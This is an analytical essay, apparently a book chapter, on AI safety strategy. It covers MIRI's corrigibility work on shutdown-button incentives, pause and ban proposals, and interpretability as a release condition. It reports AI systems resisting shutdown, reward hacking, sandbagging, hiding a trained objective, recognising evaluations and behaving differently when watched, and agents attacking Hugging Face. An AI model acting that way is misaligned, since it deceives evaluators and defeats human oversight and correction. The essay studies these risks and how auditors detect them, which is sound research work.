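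*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on the result, calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. The result supports the claim that theorists can make progress on alignment's underlying questions without a powerful system to study. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees apply to the long run rather than to any given day. Soares himself called it an interesting hint, not a full answer. It also leaves open what a trained neural network is trying to do, which a developer would need to know before release.

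MIRI was already hedging when the result appeared. In July 2016, it said in a post titled *New paper* that it would soon announce a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty, but also that it would move about half its research time to a new agenda on machine learning.

### What it left open

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being switched off. Agents are not corrigible by default, because an agent pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone changes the goal or shuts the agent down. Penalizing the agent for deceiving its operators doesn't solve this. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent would still have a reason to resist, and would look for ways to do so that fell outside the technical definition of deception.

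MIRI studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button. Suppose its designers score finishing its task at 10:

- If shutdown scores 0, the agent does best by stopping anyone from pressing the button.
- If shutdown scores 12, the agent does best by pressing the button itself.
- If the designers adjust the scores so that both outcomes are worth 10, the agent has no reason to press the button or to guard it.

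Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed the last of these, called *utility indifference*. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that any program it builds will obey the button. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined several such proposals and found none that met all the requirements they had set. They had stated the problem precisely enough for others to work on it, which counts as deconfusion, but they could not tell a developer how to build the agent.

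Outsiders also found it hard to judge how well the later work was going. In 2017 MIRI announced a new research programme, which involved building software to test its ideas, and by late 2018 it had stopped sharing results by default. Soares wrote that people would have to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### Building in order to learn

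An early commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and said from experience that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built its strategy on a similar view. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) holds that researchers rarely make rapid progress without close contact with what they are studying, and that people who only theorize may focus on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. Some of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate before a judge, also work only on large models. Anthropic accepted that it would have to work at the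 frontier to study these problems and methods, and that this could speed up the dangerous technology it worried about.

Yudkowsky and Anthropic agree that weaker systems may not show the problems of stronger ones. Yudkowsky concludes that relying on experiments is deadly, while Anthropic concludes that experimenters need stronger systems. Anthropic's position works only if there is a range of capability in which the important problems are visible and still survivable. The company acknowledged that this range might not exist, writing that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

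John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacks the reliance on trial and error in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He reasons that if developers can find and fix alignment problems by trial and error, humanity will probably survive anyway. Researchers who want to reduce the risk should therefore concentrate on cases where trial and error breaks down. He describes several ways this could happen without any sudden jump in capability:

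- *Fixes can hide problems.* An executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard will get software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback does the same. In one experiment a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.
- *Nobody may ask the right question.* An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, while its user never asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.
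- *Harm may come too slowly.* Leaded petrol performed well in engines, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to show what it did to people.

The dashboard example is the most convincing, because it requires only ordinary incentives. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning points to a similar problem. Leaded petrol is weaker support for putting theory first, because that failure was largely due to who got to decide. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and some warned against the fuel in the 1920s.

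A commenter objected that Wentworth sets up a false choice, because trial and error can work to varying degrees. The commenter argued that a technique that fixes some problems and hides others might still make the difference between survival and disaster. Wentworth answered that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so alignment researchers add nothing by helping. That answer concerns how researchers should spend their time and doesn't show that trial and error will fail, a claim to which Wentworth says he assigns a probability close to 1.

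### Steam engines and the atmosphere

The history of steam power supports the case for building first. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work a heat engine can do in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson established modern thermodynamics around 1850. By then, engineers had greatly improved the engine through measurement and trial. Carnot was also trying to explain machines that already existed, so waiting for a theory before building engines would probably have delayed the theory too.

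Gaining this knowledge involved many deaths. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. But each explosion harmed only those nearby, and the survivors could inspect the wreckage and demand better boilers.

The physicists who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere could not proceed in that way. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942, three years before the first test. The fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei in the air released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. The physicists had no good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed rates at the high end of what was plausible. Even at those rates, the gas would lose energy faster than it gained it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in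 a 1946 report, where they also called further work highly desirable.

The physicists could calculate this bound without a complete theory of the nucleus, but such a calculation is reliable only if it leaves out nothing important. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had treated lithium-7, a large part of the fuel, as inert.

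Engineers could safely learn from steam engine failures because each failure was local. Physicists at Los Alamos could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they already had most of the relevant laws. If Yudkowsky is right about the stakes, AI developers have neither advantage. They would need a bound on the risk as firm as the one at Los Alamos, while knowing about as little of the relevant theory as Newcomen did when he built his steam engine. These histories therefore support putting theory first only where theorists can produce the needed result in time, and MIRI came to doubt that they could do so for AI.

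### MIRI changes course

In 2018 Soares still thought it "very possible" to resolve enough confusion before anyone built artificial general intelligence. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its newer, largely private line of research had mostly failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. By its 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that the whole alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) said that it still supported some alignment research but that the work had gone "far too slowly".

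Because MIRI was a small organisation, its failure is weak evidence that theorists can't solve alignment, but it is better evidence that we shouldn't expect a solution soon. The chance that waiting reveals the truth, *q* in the earlier example, looks low for a wait of a few years, even when capable people spend those years on the problem.

MIRI responded by seeking a longer wait. It made public communication and policy its top priority, and *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes a halt "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". Checking whether that condition has been met is much harder than checking a calculation about nitrogen, since experts already disagree about which paths are realistic.

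Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, disputes one of the book's central arguments. Carlsmith thinks developers could control the motives and options of increasingly powerful AIs well enough to use their labour. If he is right, people could safely delegate important work to AI without first having the kind of theory MIRI set out to find in 2014.

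## Calls to pause or prohibit: the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, a much shorter halt than the worldwide one MIRI later made its main objective.

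### Two rules in one letter

The pause would have applied only to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI suggested judging a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it. Companies could have kept selling their existing models, and researchers could have kept making them safer and easier to interpret. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If companies did not agree to it quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

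The letter contains two rules, a fixed term of at least six months and a condition. The condition is that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and the greater the possible effects, the more confident they should be. The fixed term ends even if nobody has learned anything, so six months could pass with developers still not confident, and the condition could hold for years or forever. FLI did not explain which rule would prevail in that case.

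The signatories proposed that, during the pause, companies and independent experts write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A footnote cites as precedent an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", but this is a much weaker standard. A medicine with serious side effects can pose a reasonable risk to a very sick patient without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

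FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It acknowledged within days that these measures would take longer than six months. It mainly hoped the pause itself would lead companies to stop racing and start coordinating.

### What followed the letter

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised on the text. Digitimes recounts that Musk called for a pause while quietly registering his own AI company, xAI.

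No leading developer announced a pause. A year later, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Yet OpenAI might have been able to comply for much of the six months without changing its plans, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. A weakness of a rule that specifies only the length of a pause is that a developer can satisfy it between two large training runs without learning anything.

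The letter probably had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. Aguirre lists what governments did in the following year: President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT had already alarmed many people and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm because its authors lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

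### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, dropped the fixed term and kept only conditions. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and strong support from the public.

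Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories on the day of the launch. FLI reported almost 65,000 in its October newsletter. An undated count of 71,390 included 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. FLI's website showed 134,015 at some point after 23 March 2026. The first signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

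Russell also signed, but did not regard the statement as a ban in the usual sense. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a later posting of the launch press release, quotes him calling it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description fits the statement in that developers bear the burden of proof. But a developer with adequate measures would still have to wait until scientists and the public agreed that they were adequate.

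Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Most respondents (64%) thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That is a stronger claim than the poll supports, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

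The 64% also combines two groups that would disagree about lifting the ban. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said developers should build it only after confirming it is safe and controllable. Scientific agreement on safety might satisfy the 34%, but the other 30%, nearly half of those who back the ban, would have to change their minds about more than safety.

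### What would count as consensus

The statement does not define "broad scientific consensus". Most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and many own shares in those companies. A consensus that excluded them would lack much of the relevant knowledge, but critics could accuse a consensus of only these people of self-interest, as critics did with Asilomar.

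There is also more than one way to measure agreement. Suppose that 90% of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other 10% put it at 50%. An overwhelming majority thinks the risk is low, but the panel's average estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, far more than engineers would accept for a bridge. Whoever runs the process must decide whether a confident minority can keep the ban in place and what level of risk is acceptable. Scientists can estimate the risk, but the acceptable level is a political choice.

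The hardest problem is that scientists would have to agree about a system that does not exist. Climate scientists reached their consensus by measuring a climate that was already changing, and the biologists who relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA had the K-12 strain in their laboratories. The Los Alamos physicists did agree in advance, but they were reasoning from known physical laws.

Whether anyone could do the same for superintelligence depends on what they would have to show. Bengio said at the launch that scientists must find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people". That would require a very strict bound, since it covers deliberate misuse as well as accidents. It would be easier to reach a consensus that superintelligence was merely less risky than continuing without it. The statement's wording is compatible with either standard, so signatories could disagree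 about whether scientists had met its first condition.

### How a ban might work

Researchers at MIRI have worked out what a prohibition would involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

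- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors check that they use only approved methods.
- Below 10²², anyone can train a model without permission.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum these limits would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

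Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, someone with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and break the rule.

A limit on computation would not be enough by itself, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as much computation today. They therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and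 intelligence agencies. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Countries that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues leave the exact lifting conditions open, but suggest several:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
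- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

A record of solved problems is easier to check than a general feeling of confidence. But researchers would compile that record on models below the limit, and Yudkowsky expects some of the worst problems, such as strategic deception, not to appear in those models. The judges would also differ from those in FLI's statement, because an executive council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Even if scientists agreed that it was safe to proceed, one of those governments might still have strategic reasons to refuse.

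The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They admit that their plan would give up benefits from AI, surrender the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and suggest that governments build up to it in stages.

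### What a pause is for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have had little value because researchers could not have made good use of the time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

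In the terms of the earlier example, Amodei believes that *q*, the chance that waiting reveals the truth, was close to zero in 2023 and is now much higher. That is plausible for alignment research, but most of what FLI wanted from the pause was institutional. Regulators and companies did not need a deceptive model in order to set up outside audits. Amodei's plan for pacing begins by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies could have started that in 2023.

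His argument also supports a full halt better than he allows. In a later essay, he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But researchers would still have the current models if they stopped training stronger ones. If the current models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could keep learning from them for some time before needing anything more capable.

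On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, quoting the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied that pausing right away would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to begin an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

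Patel's objection is therefore about timing, and his preferred moment may be close. That same month, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, so people who plan to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as what they train, which is more intrusive.

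Sanders gave a partial answer later that month in a bill with Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval to deploy such systems. The pause has a purpose and a recognisable end, although the department could write the rules without anyone understanding the models. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently, with no condition for lifting the ban. It is unlikely to pass the current Congress.

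Other advocates have proposed more specific uses:

- *Securing the technology.* Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his reasoning: if China could steal a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.
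- *Negotiating.* Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.
- *Moving people to safety work.* Irving, who supports a pause now, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company that stops capability research can reassign its staff to alignment and to products.

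Christiano's proposal has the clearest condition for being lifted, because a laboratory can hire skilled attackers and see whether they get in. Better security would preserve the laboratories' ability to stop later, a form of option value, though it would not help them tell whether a model is aligned. Lifland's pause could also end without any new technical knowledge, since its first purpose is to make a longer slowdown possible.

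In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to build new systems safely and the ability to judge how risky they are. A pause uses the first ability and helps with the other two only if people work on them in the meantime. Patel's question is a fair challenge to a pause with no plan for that work, but a weaker challenge to Christiano and Lifland, who have told him what they would do.

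Some people would delay a pause until the public understands more. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This argument needs the same premises as any other argument for waiting. Its supporters would have to show that further progress will teach the public something in time to act on it, and that the public will not learn it through a catastrophe.

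### If rivals continue

A developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a competitor. In 2023 FLI answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer is less convincing now, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. This is why they insist on a worldwide agreement.

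Irving proposes a less risky way to find out whether rivals would follow. One company would pause, defining the pause to suit its own teams, and invite others to join. If they didn't, it would resume work. The company would risk only the time spent paused, provided that it could tell whether others had stopped. Irving concedes that this is difficult, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another's intentions, which they rarely do.

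A conditional pause answers the objection best when the leading company is well ahead. A company with a one-month lead can't run a six-month trial without losing that lead, so it may need a government to impose the same rule on its competitors.

### When the pause ends

Patel also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global pause. Developers could use all of it at once when the pause ended, and capabilities might jump instead of rising in steps that people could study.

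Suppose that the computing power available for a single training run triples every year and that, as in the estimate above, better algorithms also triple its effect every year. After a two-year pause, the next run could be effectively 3⁴ = 81 times as large as the last one. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same scale, but they would have trained and tested intermediate models first. After a six-month pause the factor would be only 3, so the objection is much weaker against the 2023 letter than against a long halt that ends all at once.

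A ban on algorithmic research would reduce the two-year jump from 81 to 9. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but would not stop companies from making them. They acknowledge that a country could quickly break the agreement using its existing chips, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They chose the looser rule so that people could keep using current AI. The coalition could still avoid a sudden jump by raising the limit in stages and testing the models trained at each one. That would take discipline, because companies with idle chips would press for a faster return.

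### Whether a pause would become permanent

The opposite fear is that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment. A pause would scare investors away and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. AI would then advance only through slow improvements in computer chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

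This argument partly undercuts the one about accumulated computing power. If investors pull out, companies will stop buying chips and have fewer stockpiled when the pause ends. A critic can worry about both outcomes, but a higher chance of one means a lower chance of the other.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of an extremely long halt is low, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from restricting AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from restricting it too little.

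Each of them has some historical support. Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work within months, but Aguirre says the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 effectively shut down the American nuclear industry, although he uses it to argue for better safety rules. The 2023 letter's examples of technologies that society has paused include human cloning and human germline modification (genetic changes that children inherit). Many countries still ban both. The letter also lists gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. The US government stopped funding some of that work in 2014 and allowed funding again three years later, after writing a review process.

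Grace is probably right that people would remember the benefits they were missing. But under the 2025 statement, development could restart only after scientists agreed and the public then consented, including some of the 30% of Americans who told FLI's pollsters that nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

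## Interpretability as a condition of deployment

Scientists who had to agree that a powerful model was safe would need evidence, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence if the model might be deceiving its testers. Interpretability researchers hope to find better evidence inside the model. If they succeed, a company or government could block the release of any model until somebody had examined its internal computations and found nothing dangerous.

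### What Amodei asked for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chooses one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He called this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Doctors prescribed lithium without knowing how it worked, but a model, unlike lithium, might act differently when it is being watched. Amodei worried most about models that might learn to deceive people or seek power. He compared asking such a model about its aims to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer might be informative but would not be reliable.

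Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the essay, Amodei considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work, and he expected scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys models above a high capability threshold. But he did not demand that deployment depend on them, and he opposed a law requiring scans, "at least at this stage", because the methods were so new that nobody could say what the law should require. He wanted companies and academics to assign more people to the research, and governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including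 how they use interpretability before release. He also wanted governments to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. If democratic countries had a lead of one or two years, he argued, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

Amodei expected a dependable scan within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, a strict rule that such AI wait for the scan could have delayed it by three to nine years, much longer than the lead he hoped to use.

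### How researchers read a model

As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms the list many times before producing the next word. A neuron is one position in the list. In early image models, researchers found neurons that stood for recognisable things, such as one that detected cars partly by responding to wheels underneath. But most neurons in language models respond to unrelated words and concepts.

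The jumble arises because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement researchers call *superposition*. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept is a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only one concept is present, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, so the concept is easy to identify. When all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement works because few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text.

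Researchers try to undo the mixing with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is the direction of a feature and each *f* is its strength, which cannot be negative. Training reduces the total of two quantities:

- the squared difference between *x* and the sum, which measures what the dictionary fails to capture
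- λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …), a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero

A person or another AI model then reads the passages where a feature is strongest and labels the feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

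A *circuit* is a group of features that act on one another. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

*Probes* are simpler, and suit a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The crudest version subtracts one group's average from the other's. Adding or subtracting the resulting direction while the model runs can strengthen or weaken the concept. Researchers call this *steering*.

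Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example of the whole process. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced the drop to features that detect harm, which combined with a refusal feature to make the model pay less attention to the correct answer. When they turned down that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%.

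The last step is the most persuasive because changing the feature changed the answers, which is stronger evidence than a label that can be wrong. However, the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to explain. People deciding on a release also need to find behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### A search for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether people could find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. They trained a version of Claude on invented documents that described odd preferences in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such preference was for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to satisfy these preferences whether or not users benefited, and to hide that it was doing so.

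Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, a digest of new research, describes how their access differed:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Sparse autoencoder features, other internals and the training data | Found the objective |
| One | Training data and unrestricted sampling from the model, but no autoencoder features | Found the objective |
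| One | Only the access an ordinary customer has | Did not find it |

The team without autoencoder features wrote the opening of a private note about what the model should avoid mentioning, and let the model complete it. Researchers who already knew the answer later compared eight techniques. Studying the training data and studying the features worked best, although keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for. Having the model play another character also showed promise, because the character could draw on the same knowledge without the same tendency to hide it.

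The game's results support giving auditors more access than customers have. They are weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, since every successful team also had the training data. The teams also had good reason to think there was something to find, whereas an auditor deciding on a release would have to recognise harmless models as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that difficult in a later game, which tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ones that were simply weaker.

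A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), depends less on access to training data. It uses two copies of a model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. AI agents equipped with the method outperformed agents with other tools at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check them against other methods.

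### What researchers examined before release

In 2025, Anthropic began to include evidence from inside its models in its system cards, the documents in which developers publish their safety tests. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recounts in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests. But it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, so its perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them.

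Researchers compared a model's activations when the prompt described a test with its activations when the prompt described a real user. They then reran their evaluations while subtracting the difference, which made the model stop treating the scenario as a test. Misbehaviour increased in some evaluations, but Anthropic judged the results good enough and released the model.

This finding could have stopped a release. If the model had begun to sabotage its users' work once it no longer recognised the tests, Anthropic could hardly have defended the original score. But the company had not set a rate of misbehaviour in advance that would block the release, so its staff had to judge the results case by case.

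Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. They found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but did not say so in its output, so someone reading only the output would have missed them. Anthropic released this model too. The finding made the tests the company had already run less informative, and the company had to judge by how much.

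Anthropic also examined the features of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then calculated which features influenced its behaviour. Some had alarming labels, such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features would be hard to use as an automatic stop, because a model asked to look for security holes ought to represent the idea of bypassing security, and one reading a spy novel might well represent the idea of avoiding suspicion.

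Outsiders cannot easily check any of these judgements. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, points out that developers give outside evaluators pre-release access voluntarily. An evaluator with only a customer's access would be in the same position as the team that failed in the auditing game.

### The case against a gate

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda argued that interpretability tools were unlikely to become dependable enough to certify a model as honest. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, and what it omits could matter. Researchers also can't tell when they have found everything, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. If the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers 3% of the model's concepts, the concept that would reveal deception could easily be in the other 97%. Nanda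 still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, and he doubted that behavioural tests would be dependable enough either.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published a broader critique the same month. They argued that a model is a complex system, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They listed methods that had excited researchers for a few years and then disappointed them. They preferred to study patterns spread across the whole network rather than build up an explanation from neurons and circuits.

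Their objection is strong against a rule that requires a full explanation, but weaker against one that requires checking for a particular warning sign, because that can be done without one. Doctors, for example, can measure the level of lithium in a patient's blood without knowing how the drug calms mania.

Google DeepMind's experience supports the same conclusion. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for the first half of the year it mainly tried to improve how well they reconstructed a model. When the team tried using them on practical tasks, it found that they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that simple probes and steering worked better for detecting or changing a known concept. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems where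 it could measure progress. Nanda says the pursuit of near-complete understanding contributed nothing to the Sonnet 4.5 result, which came from subtracting one pair of activations from another.

Interpretability tests for deployment could also become less reliable with use. Amodei compares interpretability to the hidden questions in an exam, which are useful only if students haven't practised on them. He advises developers not to train a model directly on what the tools detect, and not to consult the tools too often during one training run. Otherwise, developers may produce a model that still has a problem the tools can no longer detect.

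Letting a company repeat a scan until its model passes is a problem even if the company is honest. Suppose a scan catches a deceptive model 90% of the time. The company retrains its model after every failed scan, but the deception survives each time and the scans err independently. The chance that the model passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A regulator would have to limit the number of attempts, or require the company to explain the original failure before trying again.

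### What a narrower condition could ask

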